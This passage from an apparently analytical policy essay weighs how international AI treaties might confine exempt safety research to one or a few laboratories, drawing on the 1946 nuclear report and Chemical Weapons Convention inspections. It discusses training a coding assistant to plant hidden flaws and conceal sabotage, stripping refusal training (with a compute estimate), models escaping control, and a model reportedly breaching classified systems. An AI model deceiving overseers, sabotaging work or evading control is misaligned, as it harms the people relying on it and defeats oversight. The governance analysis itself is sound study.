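The plans above do not go into this much detail, so the following rules are inferences about how three possible arrangements would handle the experiment.

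| | One laboratory per state | A few international sites | Licensed national laboratories that replicate each other's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The team's own government, which notifies the other parties | A committee of member states that covers every site | The national regulator and a common licensing body, once a foreign laboratory has agreed to repeat the work |
| Who watches it | National inspectors, with occasional foreign visits | Resident inspectors from several countries | National inspectors and visiting staff from the partner laboratory |
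| Who can repeat it | Any other state's laboratory that learns enough about the method | Another site, using shared records | The partner laboratory, which has a duty to do so |

Allowing each state one laboratory would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for its most restricted chemicals. This arrangement would give governments the most freedom but the least assurance about one another's research. An agreement with forty members could lead to forty laboratories. Each government would approve experiments done by its own employees, and it could keep an alarming or militarily useful result to itself.

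A few international sites would handle approval better, because no government could authorise its own project. The sites could also replicate each other's results fairly easily, but this might not be very informative, because if they all used the same flawed test for deception, they would all report the same wrong answer. Giving each site its own scientific direction, as in MAGIC's fallback, would help only if each site also designed its own tests.

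The third arrangement would make replication a condition of approval, which would take extra time and computing power. The licensing body would have to decide what counts as replication. If the original team sent its finished model abroad, the partner laboratory could check only the measurement. It could check the whole finding by training a new model from the written method, but that would create a second deceptive model and a second team that knew how to make one.

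For this experiment, the rebuild is probably worth it, since a model that plants small flaws in code isn't much more dangerous than the model it came from. But rebuilding a model trained to be as good as possible at cyberattack would create a second weapon, so in that case the partner should probably check only the measurement, at the original site.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a network of government institutes with the power to pause dangerous development. If the same institutes also ran exempt laboratories, each would have to police partners whose cooperation it needed for its own research. A network would therefore probably need separate inspectors.

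### Whether more sites mean more loopholes

The main objection to a network of laboratories is that each additional site is another place where prohibited work can pass as permitted work. A national laboratory would be especially useful to a government that wanted to cheat, because the government could choose the managers. Each site would also be one more target for thieves.

Inspectors would be in short supply as well. Suppose the treaty body can recruit sixty people able to read training code and spot a disguised project. A single laboratory could have all sixty, while five sites would get twelve each and forty national laboratories would get one or two each.

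Advocates of a network can reply that common rules would make cheating harder to disguise. The treaty body could keep a register of every approved experiment, including its method and computation limit. Inspectors could then treat any unregistered run as a violation without arguing about its purpose. Some scientists support related rules. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* describes an October 2026 open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. That registry would record accidents, but a treaty body would need to know about experiments before they began.

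Replication would also help inspectors check the register. If one laboratory reports that the deceptive-coder experiment took 2 × 10^23 FLOP and its partner repeats it with half as much, inspectors should ask what the rest of the computation was for. The partner may have had better engineers, so only a large or repeated gap would be strong evidence of cheating. This comparison would miss a registered experiment that served a prohibited purpose without using extra computation.

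Cross-staffing means placing researchers from other countries in each laboratory's teams. The second posts in the AI Safety Project have a different purpose, but they show how people could divide their time between institutions. Foreign colleagues who work on the code every day would probably see things a visiting inspector would miss. A government could exclude them from a secret project, but the other parties would notice if it did so often.

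Cross-staffing is a reasonably good reply, but it conflicts with the compartmentalised research that MAGIC would require, because a scientist who knows only part of a project can't easily tell what the whole project is for. Giving foreign staff a wider view would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also teach more people from more countries how to do the dangerous work. Cross-staffing therefore suits misalignment research better than research on cyberattacks or biology, where governments would be least willing to let foreigners see everything.

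Each additional laboratory probably brings less benefit than the one before, while the risk it adds falls more slowly. A second laboratory in another country makes independent replication possible and keeps the research going if one host state seizes its site. A third could help settle a disagreement between the other two. A ninth would probably add nothing as valuable, but it would need about as many inspectors as the second. If governments disperse exempt research, two or three international sites seem better than the nine that MAGIC's fallback would allow.

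## The case against any exempted frontier laboratory

Whether governments exempted one laboratory or three, they would be allowing some researchers to do what the agreement forbids everyone else to do. Some of the strongest supporters of a ban on advanced AI would allow no exemptions, at least for now. Their objections are mainly to a laboratory like MAGIC, which would build frontier models, and may not all apply to one that could only study existing models.

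### Whether it matters who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They accept that an international project would need a ban everywhere else, because its researchers would otherwise run out of time. But they argue that even a single research institute would be dangerous under such a ban, because nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely and international cooperation wouldn't supply it. They compare the institute to a group of alchemists, who could all agree on the best available plan and still fail to turn lead into gold.

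The comparison works for one danger, loss of control. A system that pursues its own goals and can outwit its operators is just as dangerous whether a company, an army or a committee of forty states runs it. Misuse is different, because a government that fears a rival's cyberattacks has good reason to care who holds the model. International ownership might therefore greatly reduce the risk of misuse without reducing the risk of loss of control, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear.

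Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the task is impossible. They want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent. The disagreement is over whether an international laboratory could acquire the missing knowledge without a disaster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists more time to manage misalignment as a possible advantage of a project with a monopoly over regulated private companies. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a ban alone would provide the same time.

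Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the institute's managers would stop when they should. A director might see approving research as part of the job, or might not want to interrupt a run of medical advances. Scientists promising a cure for cancer would submit thousands of proposals, probably over decades, and the director would have to refuse every dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Chernobyl reactor test and the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, both in 1986. In each case, they write, people went ahead after three delays because a fourth would have been embarrassing.

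Two disasters can't show how often managers give in to such pressure, because people tend to forget the launches that engineers delayed four times and then flew safely. The pattern of three is also rather loose. According to the supplement's own notes, the earlier Chernobyl attempts were in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and the Challenger count leaves out one further postponement. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. But the worry is reasonable, and it applies strongly to MAGIC, whose staff would have to decide whether they had proved a system safe while working for an organisation that exists to build such systems.

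Opponents of the exemption raised a related dilemma in the 2023 debate over MAGIC. If the parties set the compute threshold low enough to be sure that crossing it is safe, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects and will have no good reason to leave those projects to MAGIC. If the parties set it high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, MAGIC can't safely cross it either.

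The dilemma leaves out the number of attempts. If each training run above the threshold had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26% if thirty developers did one run each, but about 3% if a single laboratory did three. A threshold can therefore be far too dangerous for everyone to cross but much less dangerous if only one laboratory crosses it. Opponents have two good replies. A 3% chance of human extinction would still be intolerable, and if sufficiently capable systems nearly always escape control, limiting the number of attempts hardly helps, because one attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe.

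They also argue that the public would accept a rule with no exceptions more readily than one that lets a supposedly more responsible group go ahead. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, is some evidence against this. The annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describe the convention as a prohibition with some narrow exemptions. However, those exemptions allow things like small-scale research on protection against chemical weapons. None lets an international body develop a stronger weapon than anyone already has, so the precedent supports exempting some research better than it supports MAGIC.

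### What the MIRI draft permits without such a laboratory

People who oppose a frontier laboratory can still support safety research. Scher and colleagues include no permanent exempt laboratory in their draft agreement, but they allow a fair amount of research.

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work: training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, methods that would let developers train outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, advances in manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. It expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. It does not mention alignment or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Research in those fields would therefore be lawful unless it fell into one of the four restricted categories.

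A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would interpret the categories and classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Controlled research could continue in any member state, which would monitor it and let the division review it. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move the boundary.

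Under Article IX, each state would have an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China could also place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A group that trained models to deceive people would be an obvious candidate. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Many of the best misalignment researchers would come from the same small group, so states would have to monitor people whose help they needed.

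Combined with the draft's rules on training and testing, these articles would treat safety research roughly as follows.

| Safety research | Permission | Place | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and examining an existing model, or training a small one | None needed | Anywhere with a small cluster, otherwise a monitored facility | Chip monitoring at the facility |
| Medium-sized training, or moderate further training of an existing model | Advance approval, using only listed techniques | The facility named in the report | American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body |
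| Larger runs for safety evaluations | Special authorisation | Left open | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Tests of newly trained models | The technical body decides | Its own facilities or monitored clusters | Its own officials |
| Safety research that would also greatly improve general AI | Only if the division classes it as controlled | Any member state | That state and the division |

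Post-training the deceptive coding assistant would exceed the newer draft's limit, so the experiment would probably need one of the special authorisations. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, would have to judge it safe. The earlier treaty draft would have left the decision to a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked it alone. The newer draft also makes no clear exception for such experiments to its list of approved techniques, so even an authorised team that had invented a new way of making a model deceptive might have to get the technique listed before using it.

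In other respects, the newer draft is more favorable to safety research. The earlier draft restricted any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency even slightly, which could have covered much interpretability work. But the earlier draft also invited states to contribute voluntarily to alignment and interpretability research, and the newer funding clause has no equivalent.

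Scher and colleagues do provide for something like a small international testing laboratory. Under Article XIII, the technical body's officials could test newly trained models for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, and check whether better prompting had made older models more capable. Most governments might see only a summary of the results, but Article X would give the United States and China all the information the technical body generated. The arrangement has one large gap, because the tests cover only models trained or further trained under the agreement. The technical body could not demand to test a stronger model that a company had finished before the agreement began.

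### How a halt could end

The MIRI draft lets safety research continue during the halt, so researchers could still gather the evidence needed to end it. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical sequence in which governments first impose the halt, then direct resources to alignment and to problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. Governments would build superintelligence only after solving those problems.

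A frontier project comes near the end of this process. The suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and expect the halt might last decades. They therefore disagree with MAGIC partly about order. MAGIC would open when the ban began and try to work out how to build advanced AI safely, whereas the MIRI plan would have researchers work that out before a frontier project began.

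It is harder to say whether the permitted research would be enough. Some critics would prefer to keep building stronger models slowly, for as long as developers can control them. They argue that progress in alignment research depends on more than time, and that better models would help both as research assistants and as subjects for experiments. Scher and colleagues doubt this because they think an AI capable of solving the hard problems might be too dangerous to use, while a weaker one might not solve them in time.

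But their view of the problem makes their condition for ending the halt difficult to meet. They expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when people could not recover from failure. If they are right, twenty years of success with today's models would be weak evidence about superintelligence. A laboratory could get better evidence by building slightly stronger models, but a halt is meant to prevent that. More intelligent researchers might be able to rely more on theory and less on experiments. This is one reason to take Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion seriously, though nobody knows whether it would work.

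### Putting enforcement first

Other opponents think a joint laboratory would address the wrong problem, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. They want governments to agree on binding limits first and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA. They argue that a laboratory with no power over companies would not change how those companies behave. They also expect that any laboratory governments did fund would be a public competitor to the leading companies, two or three generations behind them. They think a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies' projects would do more for safety, but they consider it unrealistic.

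The nuclear precedent only partly supports this order of events. The IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it some of its functions, according to the notes to the book's draft treaty. So an international institution can exist before the binding limit it later helps to enforce.

Inspectors might also achieve less than their supporters hope. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency would help find and inspect the largest data centres, but would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. This is a reason not to depend on inspectors alone, but it doesn't justify adding a laboratory.

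Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a CERN for AI with both an inspection agency and a central laboratory, which he expects to reinforce each other. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $15,000 grant for this version. Under his proposal, only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large numbers of chips. Presumably, the inspectors would stop rivals from overtaking the laboratory, and a share in the laboratory would give states a reason to admit the inspectors.

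Andrea Miotti, who helped to design MAGIC, has moved towards putting enforcement first. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published later in 2023, he still called the MAGIC proposal promising, but his proposed treaty exempts no laboratory. States would ban the development, possession and use of AI above the cap, and would ban human-level AI however much computation it took. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, mainly for verification.

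That agency would also study how to control very powerful AI, and it could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti did not specify whether the agency could train or hold models above the cap in the meantime. The same organisation would enforce the cap, do the research and decide whether its own results justified lifting the cap. The pressure on managers that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would be especially strong there.

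Miotti's call for a ban on superintelligence, published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, omits both the research agency and the laboratory. Member countries would enforce the ban with measures such as export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti argues that AI capabilities are advancing much faster than research into controlling them, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. That figure could equally support more research under a ban, so although his emphasis has changed, it is less clear that his view of the laboratory has.

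### If the laboratory may only study

Most of this case weakens if the laboratory is barred from building frontier models. Researchers can test a monitoring tool on an existing model, or train a small model to misbehave, without bringing superintelligence much closer. The threshold dilemma also matters less, because nobody would train a new model at a scale the parties considered too dangerous.

In Persuasion, Miotti quotes the head of the American National Security Agency as confirming that the AI model Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A laboratory that removed the safeguards from such a model would hold a weapon. But the model would exist with or without the laboratory, and if nobody outside the company and its government could study it, other countries would have to take their word for what it could do.

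The enforcement argument also becomes fairly weak. A laboratory for testing existing models would cost far less than one that trained new ones. Enforcement does need some of its results, since Scher and colleagues already rely on such tests to update their thresholds. Negotiators might still waste months arguing over where to put the laboratory and who should run it, but they could avoid this by agreeing on the limits first and opening the laboratory later.

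The worry about managers is the hardest to answer, because a director who granted enough sensible requests would end up running a frontier laboratory. A team might report that its model is too poor at long programming tasks to hide sabotage convincingly, and ask to improve it. Five years later, another team might point out that the laboratory's newest model is out of date and ask to train a replacement.

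The MIRI draft's limit on post-training might not stop this, because neither the definitions nor the article on training makes clear whether successive runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under the limit, but together they would total nine times the limit. A treaty that permitted a study-only laboratory would need to count all further training of a model cumulatively. It should also require that the member states, not the director, decide whether to train a new frontier model, and that they do so through a formal amendment.

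## Whether a single site makes violations easier to detect and prove

Enforcers of an agreement on AI must first detect an experiment and then prove that the agreement forbids it. Confining exempt research to one laboratory would make violations much easier to prove, but its effect on detection is less certain.

### The argument from 1946

The case for exclusive sites comes from the first attempts to control nuclear weapons. In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants how an international body might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

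In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered a plan in which nations would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check. They unanimously decided it would fail. Civilian and military work share most of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with the plutonium from its reactors. One type of uranium plant alone would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also have to look for factories built on principles they might never have heard of, and the group doubted that able people would want the job.

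Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and every plant that could make bomb material. Nations and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical tracers and small research reactors. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would break the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

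Barnard and colleagues expected violations to be easier to find as well as to prove, but that expectation depended largely on the physics and geology of uranium. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, rich deposits were rare, and the Authority's geologists would know where they were. Barnard's group thought no state could hide the whole effort, because getting from a mine to a bomb took so many large plants.

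AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but under the MIRI draft companies would keep large numbers of them to run existing models, so an inspector would have no reason to be suspicious of ten thousand chips in a monitored data centre. To partly solve a similar problem, Barnard and colleagues wanted to "denature" nuclear fuel, so that it would work in a reactor but would need difficult processing before anyone could use it in a bomb. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on AI chips would similarly help inspectors tell whether a chip was training a model or only running one. These mechanisms could expose secret training, but they would do much less to expose secret research into dangerous capabilities, because testing a model's skill at cyberattack consists mostly of running it.

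The 1946 plan also reserved research on atomic explosives for the Authority. Barnard and colleagues thought that banning this research altogether would be dangerous, because the Authority had to understand new weapons before it could decide which activities to restrict. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for a research exemption confined to one institution.

Barnard and colleagues, however, wanted to spread the institution's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that no government would gain an advantage by seizing those on its own territory. Their legal argument therefore supports a short, closed list of authorised operators, and it works almost as well for three international laboratories as for one, because exempt research anywhere else would be a violation. The legal benefit shrinks as the list grows, and it largely disappears if governments can add their own laboratories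 to it.

Nobody has tested the scheme, because the Baruch Plan, the American proposal that grew out of it, never took effect.

### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an agreement licenses many laboratories, and inspectors find a hundred suspicious experiments at them. Five are prohibited projects in disguise, and the other ninety-five are honest. The inspectors then look for evidence such as detailed records of which training method made a model better at programming in general. They would find such records in 60% of the disguised projects and 20% of the honest ones, so the evidence is three times as likely in a disguised project as in an honest one.

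Three disguised projects and nineteen honest ones would have the records, so inspectors who accused all twenty-two teams would be right about 14% of the time. That is higher than the 5% chance they would have assigned to each team before seeing the evidence, but no government would impose sanctions on that basis.

To be 95% sure that a team was cheating, the inspectors would need evidence about 360 times as likely under cheating as under honest research. Six clues, each three times as likely under cheating, would be enough if they were independent. They rarely would be, because a team that keeps one kind of detailed record probably keeps the others too.

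If only one laboratory may do such experiments, any that inspectors confirm took place elsewhere is a violation. Inspectors don't have to ask how many such experiments are done for honest purposes, because the agreement forbids those as well.

The inspectors would be less certain of a violation if they could not confirm that the experiment had happened. If they had only an intercepted message and were 70% sure that the experiment had happened, they would be 70% sure of a violation. Under the licensing system, the same doubt would lower the figure to about 10%.

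Allowing only one laboratory may not change inspectors' chance of finding a hidden experiment. But a government with its own licensed laboratory may have no reason to hide a prohibited project, because it can run the project there openly and rely on inspectors being unsure whether it breaks the rules. If the only legal site were the international laboratory, the government would have to conceal the project or give it up. Concealment costs money and limits how many people can take part, so some governments would probably abandon the project.

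The rule could also affect detection through informers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then went in and found Iran in violation of its obligations. An engineer at a licensed laboratory might not know whether her project was legitimate. If only one laboratory were allowed, an engineer anywhere else could recognise a violation just by knowing what the experiment was, which should make her more likely to report it.

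A single site would also make some violations harder to detect. Inspectors regularly visit licensed laboratories, and people who work there might notice something odd. If governments closed those laboratories, some of the cheating would move to buildings that inspectors had no reason to enter. My guess is that a single site would still improve detection slightly overall, but there are too few historical cases to show it.

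The rule works this well only if it prohibits actions regardless of intent. Models already misbehave without anyone wanting them to, so a company caught with an assistant that hides sabotage could say its training had gone wrong. Under a ban on "deliberately" misaligned models, inspectors would again have to argue about motives. A better rule would forbid particular steps outside the laboratory, such as training a model on examples that reward concealment or removing its refusal training.

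Dangerous-capability research is harder to define in this way, because companies test their own models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. If the agreement forbade those tests, companies would release models without knowing what the models could do, but if it allowed the tests, people running a covert programme could describe their work as product testing.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule

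The closest legal precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's regime for Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The treaty's Verification Annex, published online as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a state to make these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may never hold more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

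Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The convention's Verification Annex allows several exceptions.

| Where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals | Purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
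|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | All four | One tonne for the whole state | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows one facility per member state, rather than one for the world. At the end of 2024, 24 states had 28 Schedule 1 facilities, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which carries out the inspections. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* places the British facility at Porton Down, inside a government defence laboratory. The convention is therefore a precedent for limiting the number of sites and for treating large-scale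 production anywhere else as a violation whatever its purpose, but not for removing the work from national control.

The convention also avoids most arguments about purpose at the main facility, because inspectors there mainly check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed under a tonne. This is sensible for chemicals because a government that misused its lawful facility would get a very small arsenal compared with the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that eight states had declared between them. A limit on computation is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it protects less well, because a government that obtained one dangerous model could copy it as often as it liked.

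### How inspection has worked

Because there are few Schedule 1 facilities, inspectors can visit a larger share of them and spend longer at each. In 2024, the OPCW inspected 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities and spent about 21 inspector-days on each. It inspected only 3% of the general chemical plants open to inspection, and spent about eight inspector-days on each.

Senders' and recipients' records also match more often for the most restricted chemicals, those in Schedule 1. States declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both sender and recipient reported 28 of them. Among larger transfers of less restricted chemicals, 567 out of 807 showed discrepancies. The small number of Schedule 1 facilities probably explains part of the difference, but the requirement to give 30 days' notice of nearly all Schedule 1 transfers may also contribute. Some states still file late. The OPCW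 (2026) recorded that three missed the October 2025 deadline for declaring their Schedule 1 plans for 2026.

Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in any of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, although 11 raised issues that needed further attention. This could mean that states mostly obey the rules, or that a state that wants to cheat does so at a site it has not declared.

Under questioning from the OPCW, Syria amended its original chemical weapons declaration 20 times, and in doing so admitted to a production facility and four research and development sites that it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open. After the Assad government fell that December, inspectors could visit suspected sites with the new authorities' help. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) says there was no doubt that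 the old government had continually tried to mislead inspectors.

Even then, finding a site did not show what it had been used for. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a speaker tells the council that at least two places inspectors had visited in 2025 "could be declarable". Syria had a clear duty to declare such sites, but the OPCW still needed evidence of what had happened at these places before it could tell whether the duty applied.

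Inspectors also have no routine right to enter a site that a state has not declared. In June 2025, an attack hit an Iranian facility close to a declared one, and the OPCW said it had no mandate to inspect the damaged site because Iran had never declared it. The lack of a declaration doesn't suggest that anything unlawful happened there. A member state can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, but none did so in 2024. Barnard and colleagues suggested that their Authority might take its suspicions to an international court, which could ask the state to grant access. An AI agreement with a single laboratory would need a similar procedure, because covert experiments outside the laboratory would all be at undeclared sites.

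Lists of forbidden things also go out of date. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that Schedule 1 gained its first new chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. A list of forbidden AI experiments would need revising far more often.

### Why AI experiments are harder to find

Making chemical weapons requires particular ingredients and leaves residues. In 2018, inspectors at a Syrian research centre detected a chemical listed in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and six years later they were still asking the government to explain it. By contrast, an AI experiment leaves computer files, which its owners can delete.

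Secret research outside the laboratory may not need much equipment. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility, could complete 10^23 FLOP of post-training in about five months at half their peak speed. They would use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. The uranium plants of 1946 were huge and used a lot of power, which is partly why Barnard and colleagues were confident that they could be found.

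Many exempt experiments would be much smaller. For example, someone might remove the refusal training from an openly released model with 70 billion weights by training it on examples totaling ten million tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this would take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. The same sixteen chips could do that in about nine minutes.

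Inspectors could not expect to catch most small experiments run outside the laboratory. Negotiators would have to choose between banning them anyway and restricting only larger experiments to the laboratory. The second option seems better. If thousands of students and hobbyists were breaking the rule every week, inspectors would struggle to pick out a serious violation, and governments would be reluctant to punish any of them. But the single-site rule would then not cover some of the experiments that worry people most.

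Knowledge is even harder to confine. A chemist who leaves a weapons laboratory knows how to make nerve agents but still needs the ingredients. A researcher who has learned to make models better at cyberattacks needs only a model and some chips, and her next employer may lawfully own both.

Article IX of the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book would let inspectors track the jobs and whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted research. Such tracking might be practical for the most advanced work. The treaty's notes cite an estimate by David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. But many more people could carry out an exempt experiment on an existing model. A single laboratory would at least give inspectors one staff list, although the staff would go home to many countries,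 some of them to government jobs.

### Telling safety work from capability work inside the laboratory

Inspectors would still have to judge motives at the site itself. Barnard and colleagues largely avoided this problem because the Authority they proposed could lawfully do all the dangerous work, including research on explosives. If a laboratory may only study existing models, someone has to check whether a safety project is really an attempt to build a more capable model.

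A team might ask for a better programming model because its current one is bad at hiding sabotage, or simply because it wants a better programmer. The request would be the same in both cases, and so would much of the work in the first few weeks.

After that, their experiments should start to differ. Researchers studying deception would train the model to the ability they needed, then hold that roughly constant while they changed how they trained it to deceive or how closely they monitored it. Researchers pursuing capability would keep changing the training method and rank the resulting models by programming skill. Inspectors could therefore ask each team to state in advance how capable its model needs to be, and treat any further improvement as a warning sign.

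The laboratory's inspectors could also borrow a test from the Chemical Weapons Convention. At the smaller Schedule 1 facilities, inspectors check whether the quantities of chemicals are consistent with the declared purpose. The laboratory's inspectors could check whether each team's computation is consistent with its declared purpose, though a skilled team could still hide a modest amount of capability work within a legitimate computing budget.

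These checks are reasonably good for misalignment research but poor for dangerous-capability research, where the aim is to get the best possible performance. No one could establish from the records of such an experiment that it was only safety work or only capability work. MAGIC would vet what leaves the building. This would be more useful, but it would work only if everyone who knew the method kept it secret.

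Barnard and colleagues thought that inspectors had to be researchers. Engineers from the Authority they proposed would visit reactors to give technical advice, and would learn more that way than auditors could. They also wanted the Authority to choose equipment and methods that were easy to check, even if this meant leaving some uranium deposits in the ground. An AI laboratory could follow the same principle by logging every training run automatically and allowing only software that inspectors could read. This would slow its research but make the logs much harder to dispute.

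Inspectors who do research alongside their colleagues may come to want the same results. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about managers who find it hard to say no, and the same worry applies to these inspectors. At least some inspectors should report directly to the member states and take no part in the research.

### What would settle the question

Governments could test much of this before signing an agreement. They might give teams identical chips and models, ask half to carry out a genuine safety study, and secretly ask the other half to use the same study as cover for building a model that is better at programming. Inspectors who didn't know which teams were which would read the logs, interview the staff, and judge which studies were genuine.

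If inspectors hardly ever confused cheating with compliance, governments could safely license several laboratories, and the strongest argument for allowing only one would be much weaker. If the inspectors' evidence was only about three times as likely under cheating as under compliance, as in the worked example, a short, closed list of authorised laboratories would be much more valuable. But then the inspectors couldn't reliably police the authorised laboratory either, which would be a reason to restrict its work severely or not to open it. A trial with twenty teams could reveal weak inspectors, but it would take hundreds of teams to show that inspectors were good enough to justify sanctions on their judgement alone.

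Another exercise could test whether a single site makes violations easier to detect. A government would let a team attempt a prohibited experiment somewhere on its territory, and foreign inspectors would try to find it. They would run the exercise several times with licensed laboratories operating nearby and several times with those laboratories closed. If the inspectors succeeded about equally often in both cases, the single site would help only with proof. If most of their leads came from colleagues and few from chip records or electricity use, protecting whistleblowers would probably do more for detection than reducing the number of laboratories.

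Researchers could also measure how much computation existing misalignment and dangerous-capability studies have used. If most could run on sixteen chips, a single-site rule would either allow most of that research outside the laboratory or ban experiments that inspectors would be unlikely to detect.

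## Whether a single site is safer from theft, sabotage and accident

A single laboratory would hold models stripped of their safeguards, models trained to deceive, and the methods for making both. Keeping them in one place could make them easier to guard, but a failure there would do more damage.

Having fewer sites usually reduces the risk of theft, because a thief needs to get into only one of the places that hold a model. It also makes the research easier to sabotage, because a saboteur who wants to stop it has to reach every site. The risk of accidents, in which a model under test reaches computers outside the laboratory, depends mainly on how well each site contains its tests.

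### The arithmetic of theft and sabotage

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five sites each hold everything and each has a 5% chance of a theft in any year. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If governments instead pooled their guards and engineers at one site, they might cut its risk to 2%. Each of the five sites would need a risk of about 0.4% to match that. Even without the extra protection, the single site's risk would be 5%, and it would have to exceed 23% before the five sites were safer.

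For sabotage, suppose the same percentages are the yearly chances that an attack shuts a site down. With a single site, there would be a 2% chance of stopping all research. With five sites that fail independently, the chance that all of them go down in the same year is 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. The five would lose more work on average, because each is more likely to go down, but some research would almost always continue.

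| | One site at 2% | Five independent sites at 5% | Five sites at 5% that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft in a year | 2% | 23% | 5% |
| At least one theft in ten years | 18% | 92% | 40% |
| All work halted at some point in a year | 2% | About 1 in 3 million | 5% |

The ten-year figures matter because a halt might last decades, and one theft could be enough to defeat the purpose of the laboratory.

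The last column of the table shows an extreme case of shared weaknesses. Five laboratories that buy the same chips and run the same software could all have the same flaw. In the extreme case, a theft somewhere in the network is less likely than it would be with independent sites, because the thefts happen in the same years. But the network no longer protects against sabotage. Real sites would fall between this case and full independence. If a shared flaw had a 1% yearly chance of disabling all five, the chance of a complete halt would be about 1%, half the single site's figure. A network would still be better against sabotage, though by much less than the simple calculation suggests.

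In the example, each of the five sites holds everything, so a spy agency would gain no more from a single site, and with five to choose from it could pick the weakest. This counts against the common objection that a single site would be a richer prize and would attract stronger attackers. The objection resembles a point in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which expects AI data centres in general to attract capable states because they concentrate so much value.

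The objection is stronger if a network divides its material. If each of five sites held a different fifth, the network would lose 5% of its material a year on average and would almost never lose everything. If attackers then concentrated on the single site and tripled its risk to 6%, it would lose slightly more on average, and any loss would be total. Dividing the work by subject seems practical, because a team that studies cyberattacks rarely needs the biology results.

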